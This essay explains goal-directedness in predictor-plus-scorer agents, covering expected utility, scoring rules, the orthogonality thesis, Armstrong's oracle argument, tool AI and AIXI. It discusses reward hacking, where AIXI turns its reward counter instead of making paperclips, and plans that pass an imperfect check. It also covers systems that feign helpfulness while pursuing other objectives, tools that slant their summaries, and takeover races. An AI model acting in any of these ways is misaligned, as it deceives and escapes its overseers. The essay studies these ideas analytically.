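# Goals in agents built from a prediction engine and a scorer over actions

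## The design and what it would mean for it to have a goal

A prediction engine, or predictor, is a system that gives probabilities for what will happen. A designer can turn one into an agent, a system that acts, by adding a scorer. The scorer gives each available action a number based on what the predictor forecasts would follow from it, and the machine takes the action with the highest number. Philosophers and computer scientists who write about artificial agents often discuss this design. It is about the simplest design that seems to have a goal, and the goal seems to be entirely in the scorer, which a programmer could write to favor any outcome.

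That appearance raises two questions. One is how much the scorer has to specify before the agent has a well-defined goal, since a line of code that counts paperclips may specify less than its programmer supposes. The other is whether the predictor, which must already be powerful to forecast the consequences of arbitrary actions in a complicated world, contains goal-directed structure that nobody wrote into the scorer.

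### The rule and a worked example

Write P(o | a) for the probability that the predictor gives to outcome o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) for the number that the scorer attaches to o. For every action open to it the agent computes

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summing over all outcomes o,

and it takes the action with the largest total. U is a utility function, a function that assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The total is the action's expected utility.

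Suppose the agent has three options. Opening a factory gives a 60% chance of 1,000 paperclips and a 40% chance of none. Buying wire and bending it by hand gives 400 for certain. Waiting gives none. If the scorer counts paperclips, the factory scores 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 600, the wire scores 400 and waiting scores 0, so the agent opens the factory.

If the predictor stays the same but the scorer counts cups, the forecasts already cover what it needs, because an outcome is a whole state of affairs. For example, the premises might contain a kiln that will produce 50 cups if nobody disturbs it. The factory would need the kiln's space, and the wire would use most of the money for clay.

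| Action | Forecast | Score, counting paperclips | Score, counting cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a factory | 60%: 1,000 paperclips, no cups; 40%: no paperclips, no cups | 600 | 0 |
| Buy wire | 400 paperclips, 20 cups | 400 | 20 |
| Wait | no paperclips, 50 cups | 0 | 50 |

The cup-counting agent waits, though not one probability has changed.

A change in the forecasts can also change the choice. If the predictor lowers the factory's chance of success to 35%, the factory scores 350 and the paperclip-counting agent buys wire. At the original 60%, the agent would also buy wire if its scorer gave 1 to any outcome with at least 400 paperclips and 0 to everything else, because the wire would then score 1 and the factory 0.6. Someone who saw only the purchase could not tell these cases apart.

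The paperclip scorer contains no reference to wire. Buying wire scores 400 only because the predictor expects it to lead to paperclips. If the wire turned out to be too brittle to bend, the score would drop to zero with no change to the scorer. This is the difference between a terminal goal, which an agent pursues for itself, and an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps with something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI whose arguments shaped much of this literature, explains the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* using the same kind of decision system. In his example of giving penicillin to a sick sister, the utility function assigns values to the outcomes (she lives, she dies), and the value of giving the drug is calculated from the probabilities of those outcomes. He compares the two kinds of value to integers and floating-point numbers in a programming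 language that never converts one into the other.

### Why forecasts have a standard and targets do not

The two parts differ in how anyone could check them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this difference in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use "steering" to mean getting the world to some destination.

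Yudkowsky and Soares begin their account of prediction with a grading scheme that fails because it trains the predictor to exaggerate. The scheme rewards a predictor in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. If an event has an 80% chance, a predictor that reports probability q earns 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) on average. This rises with q, so reporting 100% earns the most, 0.8, while reporting the true 80% earns 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64, which leaves out the 0.04 from cases when the event doesn't happen.)

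Grading by the logarithm of the probability fixes this. The average grade becomes 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.8. With natural logarithms, reporting 80% averages about −0.50, reporting 50% averages −0.69 and reporting 99% averages −0.93, while reporting 100% has a one-in-five chance of an infinitely bad grade. Statisticians call a grading rule proper if reporting one's true probabilities gives the best expected grade, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Other rules are also proper, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that only the logarithm gives the same total whether the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground are treated as two questions or as one question with four answers.

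So two predictors with the same information should converge as they improve, since both are checked against the same events. But a predictor inside an agent can be checked only on its forecasts about actions that somebody takes. If the agent buys wire, nobody finds out whether the factory would have succeeded, so the 60% forecast is never checked. For forecasts like that, one has to trust that the predictor's skill carries over.

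A programmer can grade forecasts for accuracy, but the scorer has no such test. Once paperclips are the target, the programmer can check whether the scorer counts them correctly. But to call the choice of paperclips over cups an error, the programmer needs another ranking of outcomes, which amounts to another scorer. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two generals on opposite sides of a war. The generals may be equally skilled and will forecast much the same things from the same reports, yet they are trying to bring about opposite results. A philosopher who holds that some ends are objectively better than others can reply that a standard does exist, but grading forecasts for accuracy would not apply that standard to the scorer.

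The best-known formal result here is the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with given probabilities, and it assumes four things about an agent's preferences. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Its preferences never run in a circle. Mixing a third lottery into both options in the same proportion never reverses a preference. No outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. For any agent that meets these conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does.

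The construction assigns utility 1 to 1,000 paperclips and utility 0 to none. The utility of 400 paperclips is then the chance of getting 1,000, rather than none, that the agent values the same as getting 400 for certain. If that chance is 40%, then 400 paperclips have utility 0.4, and the agent chooses the factory, which has an expected utility of 0.6. If it is 70%, they have utility 0.7, and the agent chooses the wire. Both agents satisfy the theorem's conditions, as does one that would pay to have every paperclip melted down. The zero and unit of the utility scale are also arbitrary. Doubling every utility and adding ten turns 600, 400 and 0 into 1,210, 810 and 10 without changing any decision.

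The conditions therefore limit the form of an agent's preferences but leave their content open, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares call the utility function "a completely free parameter". They also take the theorem to show that any efficient pursuit of outcomes can be split, "roughly", into probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. This goes a little beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which takes the probabilities in its lotteries as given. Later work, most notably Leonard Savage's, derived beliefs and utilities together from choices. The theorem also does not imply that an agent meeting the conditions contains a scorer as a separate component. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that real AI systems need not divide so cleanly, and that good prediction itself requires some steering.

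### Three senses of a well-defined goal

People mean different things by a well-defined goal, and an agent can have one in one sense but not in another. Saying that the agent's goal is whatever its scorer rates highly therefore doesn't settle whether it has a well-defined goal.

In the least demanding sense, an agent of this design has a goal if its scorer assigns one number to any outcome that the predictor can describe. The rule for choosing actions cannot run without such a scorer, so every working agent of this design has a goal in this sense, though the goal may be empty. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, mentions the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. A scorer for that goal meets the definition, but it gives every outcome a zero, so the agent has no basis for preferring one outcome to another.

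One can also require that the function refer to things in the world. The scorer receives only descriptions of outcomes, so what it favors depends on what those descriptions refer to. If they are forecasts of the reading on a counter at the factory door, then turning the counter forward by hand scores as well as making paperclips and probably takes less effort. Or the scorer might look up a quantity inside the predictor's model that happened to track paperclips during testing but stops tracking them once the model changes. In both cases the function is just as definite as before, but an engineer who reports that the machine's goal is to make paperclips is wrong.

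In the remaining sense, an agent has a goal if its behaviour in situations it has never met follows from that goal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, bases an account of goal-directedness on this kind of generalisation in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. Shah imagines two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules by searching through the possible continuations, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the table loses to almost anyone. On Shah's account, a system is goal-directed if, for some goal, one can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal.

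A system can have a scorer and a search over actions and still not meet this description. An agent could search its options for the one whose name begins with the letter A, which Shah does not want to count as pursuing a goal. People, by contrast, are often goal-directed without any goal written into the brain for choosing actions. Shah admits to having no theory that separates real goals from the letter-A kind, so the account relies on intuition to tell them apart.

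Shah argues that maximising the expected value of some utility function is not enough to give a system a goal, because every system does it. Let U(h, a) be 1 if a is the action the system would take after a history of events h, and 0 otherwise. The system maximises this function perfectly. This is true even of the lookup table and of a robot that only twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, puts the argument in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed.

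Shah's construction works only because the utility function U can depend on the agent's own actions. A scorer that depends only on the number of paperclips in existence cannot reward a twitch in itself. The scorer's function is also fixed beforehand, which matters because Shah's construction derives U from the behaviour afterwards. Shah expects a system that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, since a function someone has written down must be fairly simple. This supports the idea that the predictor-scorer design has a goal in this sense, though Shah's expectation is about typical cases and comes without proof.

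Shah was criticising an inference about advanced AI in general. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, lays out the argument that sufficiently capable systems will behave as if they were maximising expected utility, from which it is easy to conclude that they will have goals. Shah denies that this conclusion follows. The reply to Shah calls the reasoning technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah that there is a push towards goal-directedness. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, because Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems for practical reasons, and objects only to presenting this as a consequence of the mathematics.

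There is also a dispute over whether goal-directedness in this sense is a fact about the system at all. Shah allows that "it is pursuing a goal" may be merely the best model available to an observer who knows little about the machine, or may be a model that predicts the machine's behaviour precisely. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and finds problems with both behavioural and mechanistic definitions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents measurement as more promising, but argues that behaviour alone is unreliable evidence because a system with the wrong objectives may still act helpfully for as long as helpfulness serves them. The scorer partly avoids this difficulty because an engineer can read its function, but any goals that had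 formed inside the predictor could not be inspected that way.

### The paperclip maximiser and the orthogonality thesis

The usual example of an agent with a scorer that nobody would want is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical agent whose only terminal goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* defines its utility as the number of paperclips times the seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. In the factory example, by contrast, a paperclip would count in full even if it were melted down the next morning.

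Yudkowsky mentioned such a machine on the Extropians mailing list in March 2003. The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented a paper with the same example that summer, and it is unclear who thought of it first. Bostrom uses the example twice in the paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first uses it to illustrate that an artificial intellect need not have humanlike motives, since a superintelligence whose sole goal is something arbitrary, such as making paperclips, seems to him perfectly possible. He later uses it to warn that well-meaning programmers could make a big mistake in the goal system and create a superintelligence that converts the earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

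These uses call for different evidence. One coherent design is enough to show that the agent is possible, and the obvious candidate is a predictor joined to a scorer that counts paperclips. A forecast also needs premises about what developers will try to build and what their methods will produce, which the formula for expected utility doesn't supply. The example is rarely meant literally as a forecast. According to a comment on Arbital's page, people who predict a paperclip maximiser usually mean an AI with some goal far enough from human preferences that the result is just as worthless to us.

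People disagree about how the AI in the paperclip story comes to have a bad goal. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the forum where much of this discussion took place, many readers thought the story was about people who tell a machine to make paperclips and get what they asked for. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a case where the developers aim at another goal and the AI's internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary from outside. The new name refers to tiny molecular squiggles, which no person would request. Only the version about instructions fits a hand-written scorer.

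The general claim behind the possibility use is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends it as the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final (that is, terminal) goals it could have. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so the thesis leaves open whether some goals are foolish or wicked. He allows for exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote he adds that the thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

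Arbital distinguishes two strengths of the thesis. The weak form says that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself, because pursuing the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The article's test is to imagine aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and under the strong form an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do at least as well. If the aliens paid instead for keeping a certain cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe at zero, nobody could work out how to earn the money, and the thesis does not imply that any agent could. It also does not imply that every architecture is compatible with every goal, only that each tractable goal is compatible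 with some possible design.

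## An oracle connected to a program that picks actions

The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is true if at least one kind of machine would accept almost any goal. In *General purpose intelligence* (2012), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a simple candidate that combines a machine that answers questions with a separate program that acts on the answers. He wrote the paper for philosophers who expect a clever enough AI to work out the right morality and adopt it. Like Bostrom, he makes exceptions for goals about the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for the agent to handle.

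An oracle, as he uses the word, is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including hypothetical questions about the future. The argument goes like this:

1. Someone builds an oracle.
2. Someone builds an AI of roughly human ability with a goal G.
3. An engineer connects the two. The human-level program goes through its possible actions, asks the oracle what each would lead to, and takes the one that best achieves G.
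4. The result is a superintelligent AI with goal G.
5. So anyone who thinks that no superintelligence could have goal G must deny that the oracle or the human-level program can exist.

Armstrong gives a separate argument for the human-level program. People have had an enormous range of goals, and they also work hard for goals they don't share if someone pays or threatens them. A programmer could build a similar arrangement into one AI, with a capable part that wants some internal reward and a simple part that gives the reward whenever G advances. The simple part only has to recognise progress towards G, so the method works for any goal that is easy to check.

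Armstrong thinks it very implausible that nobody could build the remaining part, the oracle, because any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions anyway. If superintelligences could have only a few goals, this general skill would have to disappear as soon as someone changed the goal.

The combined machine passes Armstrong's informal test for having a goal, which is that an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. It passes because, in any situation, the oracle predicts what each action would do and the program picks the one that serves G. Armstrong's test is close to Shah's account of goal-directedness.

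A determined opponent could still accept the conclusion about oracles. One reader of the draft suggested that minds might need philosophical ability to improve beyond some level of intelligence, and that this ability might lead them all to the same goal. In that case any oracle would have that goal too, and might answer in ways that serve it. Armstrong replied that he was trying to show that this was very unlikely, not impossible. The dispute is then about the argument's assumption that an oracle doesn't need goals of its own.

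### Building the maximiser from questions of fact

Arbital has a version in which even the program that picks actions works without any judgment about what is good. A paperclip maximiser needs to know how many paperclips a given action would produce and which action would produce a large number of them. Both are questions of fact. David Hume observed that nobody can derive a statement about what ought to be from statements about what is without assuming some other "ought". The argument needs only the weaker point that one can work out facts without settling what ought to happen, just as people can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether they should go outside.

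The machine could take a person apart for raw material without this reflecting any disagreement about the value of human life. Its choice would be evidence only that the person's atoms can be made into paperclips. The goal comes from the programmer, who chose which question to ask and wrote the code that carries out the answer.

A person whom aliens paid to make paperclips would ask the same two questions, so being able to answer them can't depend on wanting paperclips for their own sake. That person would also keep eating, and would study metallurgy if it led to more paperclips later. Arbital uses this to argue against the idea that a maximiser without curiosity would fall behind in science. If an outsider can see that neglecting science would mean fewer paperclips, an equally capable maximiser can see it too.

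Arbital's other arguments vary in strength. One is that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that at least one of them has a given property has many chances to be true. As the article notes, this gives about as much support to the claim that some mind believes 2 + 2 = 5. Another argument is that a maximiser able to rewrite itself would keep its goal, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people.

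Some mathematical specifications of agents also allow any utility function. (Armstrong's draft cited AIXI as accepting any goal, but it is a poor example because it can pursue only functions of its own sensory input.) These agents need impractical amounts of computing power. They disprove the claim that every possible mind must share a goal, but someone could still hold that only certain goals remain possible once engineers make the algorithms practical.

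### Proposing plans and checking results

In the third step of Armstrong's argument, the program "will go through possible actions". If it chooses one of ten actions twenty times in a row, there are 10^20 possible plans. Asking the oracle about all of them would take more than 3,000 years at a billion questions a second.

The program therefore has to choose which plans to ask about, and it has only human-level ability to do so. If it proposed 1,000 plans at random, the chance that they included even one of the best billionth of all plans would be about one in a million. The oracle would judge all 1,000 perfectly, but it would almost certainly never be asked about one of the best. The combined machine would still do much better than a human-level agent working alone, since it would avoid every proposed plan that fails for reasons no human could foresee. But a superintelligence that invented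 its own plans could beat it, because the machine can only choose among plans that a human-level program comes up with.

The program could instead query the oracle with harder questions. For each of the ten possible first steps, it could request the largest number of paperclips that anyone could reach from there. It could then take the best step and repeat the process for the second step and each later one. In a world without chance events, the program would find the best of the 10^20 plans with 200 such questions.

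These are still questions of fact, but the oracle can answer them only by finding, in effect, the continuations that produce the most paperclips. The predictor now does the search for means that the program did before. The target still comes from outside, because the same oracle would look for ways to make cups if asked about cups. But such an oracle is a general-purpose planner, which is more than the word "predictor" suggests. When Armstrong lists what an opponent of orthogonality must deny, he puts oracles and general-purpose planners in the same line.

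The program must also recognise G in a report about a future that hasn't happened. Counting paperclips in a report is easy (leaving aside what "paperclip" refers to inside the oracle's model of the world). It is much harder to judge from a description whether a society a hundred years from now would be just.

A long search makes the errors of an imperfect check matter much more. Suppose one plan in a billion achieves the goal, and the check wrongly passes one plan in a million. Then about a thousand bad plans pass the check for every good one, and a program that takes the first plan to pass will almost always take a bad one. An observer who watched the program in many situations would conclude that its goal was to pass the check.

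### What usually goes with an action, and what the action causes

A predictor can mislead the program with a correct answer, because the question "What happens if we do this?" has two meanings. It can mean what usually happens when people do this, or what would happen if the agent stepped in and did it. The answers can differ when something else influences both the action and the outcome.

Suppose a paperclip factory sometimes runs a night shift. Steel is cheap in half of all months. With the day shift alone, the factory makes 1,000 paperclips a month when steel is cheap and 400 when it is expensive. Adding a night shift tires the crew, which lowers output by 100 paperclips a month whatever the price of steel. The managers don't know this, and they run the night shift in 80% of the months when steel is cheap and 20% of the months when it is expensive.

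| | Cheap steel | Expensive steel | Average in months when managers chose it | Average if the agent does it every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 900 | 300 | 780 | 600 |
| Day shift only | 1,000 | 400 | 520 | 700 |

Steel was cheap in 80% of the months with a night shift, so those months averaged 0.8 × 900 + 0.2 × 300 = 780 paperclips. It was cheap in only 20% of the months without one, which averaged 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 400 = 520. A predictor trained on the factory's records will therefore forecast 260 more paperclips in a month with a night shift. But an agent that runs the night shift every month, whatever steel costs, averages 0.5 × 900 + 0.5 × 300 = 600, when it could have averaged 700 without it.

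Arbital's phrase "conditional on action" could mean either of two probabilities, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes. P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome among cases where the action occurs, and P(o | do(a)) is its probability if someone intervenes to bring the action about. A maximiser that is meant to cause paperclips needs the second, even if its designer writes the formula as P(o | a).

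Grading forecasts for accuracy doesn't remove the problem. On the factory's old records, a proper scoring rule gives the best grade to a predictor whose forecasts average 780 for months with a night shift. That average correctly describes the records, but the agent needs a forecast of what would happen if it chose to run a night shift.

The difficulty disappears if the agent knows the price of steel before it asks, because the night shift loses 100 paperclips at either price. Some decision theorists defend the use of ordinary conditional probabilities partly on the grounds that an agent usually knows enough about its own reasons for acting to correct for such cases. An oracle that understood the question as people mean it would also avoid the difficulty. The problem arises when engineers train a predictor on records of what other people did and then use its predictions to pick actions.

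### Reporting the best action instead of taking it

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI that calculates the best action but doesn't carry it out. Gwern Branwen quotes his argument at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* before disputing it. Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by things like distance and likely traffic and then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, ignore it or change the settings.

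Karnofsky compares the instructions for a tool and an agent. Both the tool and the agent first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, whereas the agent carries out the action. He thinks it is a category error to say that a tool "wants" something, and that a tool has no reason to trick anyone.

The scorer and the search are the same in both programs. If having a goal only means having a function that ranks outcomes, then Google Maps has one. The answer looks different if a goal has to explain behaviour in new situations, because Google Maps's behaviour is displaying routes. If a driver distrusts motorways and takes a slow back road whenever the app suggests a motorway, a program that chose its displays to shorten journeys would suggest the second-best route or exaggerate the traffic on the back road. Google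 Maps would still suggest the motorway, because it displays the route with the highest score. A goal of short journeys would therefore predict its displays wrongly.

This depends on how the program presents its answers. If it searched through possible summaries and scored each one by what the driver would do after reading it, it would be an agent whose actions were summaries. It also depends on the driver, because a map and a driver who follows its every instruction together form Armstrong's machine, with a person as the part that acts. A program that only reports answers doesn't have the goal itself, but the larger system does for as long as the driver follows the instructions.

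Gwern expects people to remove the human from the decision process. If a human accounts for half of the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, the humans used to contribute a lot, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games. Gwern also argues that an agent can always match a tool, since it could learn to do nothing but answer questions. He argues that the agent will often become more intelligent than the tool because it can choose what to learn from.

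Most of this is about what people will build and how well it will work. It gives reasons to doubt that tools will stay tools, but Karnofsky could accept much of it and still say that a tool has no goal. Gwern also takes from Armstrong a point that is more awkward for Karnofsky, which is that a summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to people or present the proposal as favorably as possible. The user can reject only what the summary reveals, so the safety of the arrangement depends on the summary as well as on the missing last step.

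### From capable agents back to predictors

Armstrong builds an agent from a predictor. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) do the reverse, recovering a predictor from an agent. They prove that anyone who can observe a sufficiently general agent's choices can use them to reconstruct an approximate model of its environment.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. At each step the agent sees the current state s in full and picks one of at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent receives a goal, such as eventually reaching a certain state or reaching several in order. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives, any of which counts as success. The agent is deterministic, and for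 every goal up to depth n its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Under these assumptions, the choices determine an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time, a perfect agent with goals of depth 51 gives an error of at most 0.1. Reducing this bound to 0.01 takes a depth of 5,001. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one needs a depth of 101 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. So even an agent that often fails must have a good model if its goals are deep enough, although it may know very little about rare events.

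The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that a machine bends wire correctly 70% of the time, and an experimenter wants to learn this from the agent's behaviour, without looking inside it. For different values of k, the experimenter gives the agent the goal of either pulling lever A and then having at most k successes in twenty attempts, or pulling lever B and then having more than k. A perfect agent bets on the likelier outcome, so it pulls B when k is 13 or less and A when k is 14 or more. The experimenter sees the switch at 14 and divides by 20 to get 0.7.

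Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they broke the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. At one half, the agent could toss a coin over every bet and reveal nothing. The result also holds when the agent sees the state imperfectly or not at all, because the best way to win these bets is to pick the right lever and then move at random for as long as it takes. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for slowness.

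None of this shows that a predictor contains a goal. The theorem infers models from goal-reaching agents, not the reverse, and a printed table of the transition probabilities is a perfect model that takes no actions. The goals are also given to the agent from outside. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning, which uses a model and a goal to find what to do, and inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a model and behaviour to find the goal. Their method uses behaviour and the goal to find the model. They claim only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent plans with it. If an agent's goals must all be met at the next step, its choices give no information about the probabilities.

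The theorem partly supports Armstrong's argument. Richens and colleagues note that one can use an accurate model to find good behaviour for any well-defined objective. An engineer could therefore extract the model from an agent that follows many different instructions and connect it to a scorer for G. But the theorem doesn't cover a superintelligence devoted to one fixed goal, because nobody can give it the other goals that the extraction method requires. Someone who thinks predictive skill comes only with certain goals could say this is the case that matters.

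### Objections to the strong form

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which claims that pursuing a goal adds no extra difficulty. She proposes what she calls the obliqueness thesis instead (2024). Taylor accepts that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, and doesn't think that all intelligent minds end up with the same goal. But she argues that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed, because some values also change as a mind becomes more capable.

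Taylor argues that a difference in beliefs can be offset by a difference in values. Suppose one agent thinks cheap and expensive steel are equally likely and values every paperclip the same. Another thinks the chance of cheap steel is 2/3, but gives half value to any paperclip made while steel is cheap. If an action yields x paperclips when steel is cheap and y when it is expensive, the first agent scores it (x + y)/2 and the second (x + y)/3, so they always make the same choices. Taylor infers that if beliefs change with intelligence, it would be surprising if values didn't.

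This argument is weaker against an agent with a separate predictor and scorer. Engineers can compare the predictor's forecasts with the actual price of steel, and they can read the scorer, which in the second agent would have to mention steel. The argument is stronger where nobody can do either, as with a human brain, or with forecasts that no event will ever test.

Taylor also questions the thought experiment about the aliens, because a person who makes paperclips for money has a belief about payment in place of a desire for paperclips, and a cleverer person might revise that belief. She warns that designs which separate beliefs from values have often failed in theory, because a large search inside the system could produce a process with its own aims. This is a serious worry for an oracle, since the argument for the combined machine assumes that the oracle's answers serve no purpose except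 accuracy. Not every oracle would necessarily have the problem. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are three degrees from being the same thing, but admits that it is unclear what question this answers.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality. But it argues that such an agent would lose a long competition to agents that valued intelligence and keeping their options open as ends in themselves. The paperclip maximiser would have to keep translating its everyday idea of a paperclip into whatever physics it discovered, and would have to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable.

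Several readers replied that this misses the thesis. Arbital presents orthogonality as a claim about what someone could design, and everyone agrees that competition favours some goals over others. The essay opens by targeting a different claim, that a self-improving AI should be expected to keep a crude goal left over from training. Another reader objected to the idea that a superintelligence would give up its goal once it noticed the goal was an accident of training. People know that their values come from evolution and still keep them.

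The essay treats lock-in as the strongest objection. An AI with a crude goal might need to win only once, if it could then prevent any rival from arising. The essay answers that holding power forever would take a great deal of intelligence. That may be true, but a paperclip maximiser would have good reason to develop that intelligence in order to make more paperclips. The objection therefore depends on how much a crude goal handicaps the AI.

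Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a way to estimate this in the comments on Arbital's page. In his example, two projects race to take over the world, and their productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. Christiano adds that the handicap matters more over a longer period, because luck averages out. If an agent lost 5% of its size relative to a rival every year, it would be 0.6% of the rival's size after a century. So selection against a slightly inefficient goal could be weak in a short race and overwhelming in a long one, and the essay doesn't estimate which applies.

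Christiano has doubts about the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. He thinks the only robust argument for orthogonality is that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, which is little evidence about efficient agents. Yudkowsky was about 99% confident in the thesis. Christiano found that much too high, though he would call the thesis very likely if an agent needed to be only half as efficient as its best rivals.

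One failure he imagines is that a powerful system has many competing internal processes and must keep working to stop them from growing for their own sake. A system whose goal was to expand could let them grow. Another possible failure is that a system's goal may have to shape its behaviour at every level, so that nobody can direct a large general-purpose engine with a tiny specification. That would count against connecting an oracle to a simple scorer, at least as the most efficient way to build such an agent.

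If orthogonality did fail, Christiano expects that human values would be more likely than paperclip-making to be a goal that a powerful AI couldn't be given. Arbital also reports his worry that engineers might be able to supervise only goals defined directly on what a system senses. They could then make a powerful AI care about its inputs but not about anything beyond them.

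## AIXI, whose goal is its own reward signal

AIXI, the most exact version of the predictor-scorer design, has a goal of this kind. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, and it exists only as an equation. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It starts with no knowledge of its surroundings beyond a preference for simple explanations, and it picks actions to maximize its total future reward.

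### The equation

Let aₖ, oₖ and rₖ be the action, observation and reward at the present step k, and let m be the last step of AIXI's life. Then AIXI's action is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the final sum covers every program q that outputs o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ when it receives the actions a₁ … aₘ.

The equation is easiest to read from the right, where the final sum is the predictor. It includes only programs that reproduce everything AIXI has seen so far and then produce the future under consideration. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff used this weighting in the 1960s to predict sequences of symbols, and Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains that AIXI's version adds actions. Because the programs take actions as inputs, they predict what would follow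 if AIXI took a given action, which is what the agent in the night-shift example needed.

The square bracket is the scorer, which only adds up rewards. The alternating sums and maxima to its left choose the action. Each sum averages over what AIXI might see next, and each maximum assumes that AIXI will then do whatever is best given what it has seen. AIXI can therefore plan to run an experiment and choose its next action based on the result.

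According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is the best possible agent in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Other agents can still beat AIXI in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI's equation exactly. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI more a formal definition than an algorithm because it is only "limit-computable", meaning that a program could at best produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer.

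### From paperclips to the counter

Suppose a factory owner wants paperclips and sets AIXI's daily reward to the number by which a counter advances that day, normally one for each paperclip made. AIXI would get the same reward for turning the counter directly, and it may be able to do that faster than it can make paperclips.

AIXI would have to discover this, and its equation determines when finding out is worthwhile. Suppose a day of bending wire makes nine paperclips, while a day of turning the counter by hand advances it by ten. Two programs fit everything that has happened so far. In one, the reward is the number of paperclips made, and in the other it is the counter's advance. If the second program is two bits longer, it has a quarter of the first one's weight, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%, ignoring all other programs.

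With 100 days left, bending wire every day earns 900. Turning the counter every day has an expected reward of only 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. But AIXI could test the counter by turning it for one day. If the reward arrives, it can continue and earn 1,000 in all. If not, it can go back to bending wire and earn 891 over the remaining 99 days. The expected reward is 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 891 = 912.8, so AIXI runs the test. The reward does come from the counter, so AIXI keeps turning it for the remaining 99 days.

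The test is worth running if AIXI has more than 36 days left. AIXI would need 9,216 days, or about 25 years, if the program about the counter were ten bits longer than its rival, and about 26 million years if the program were thirty bits longer.

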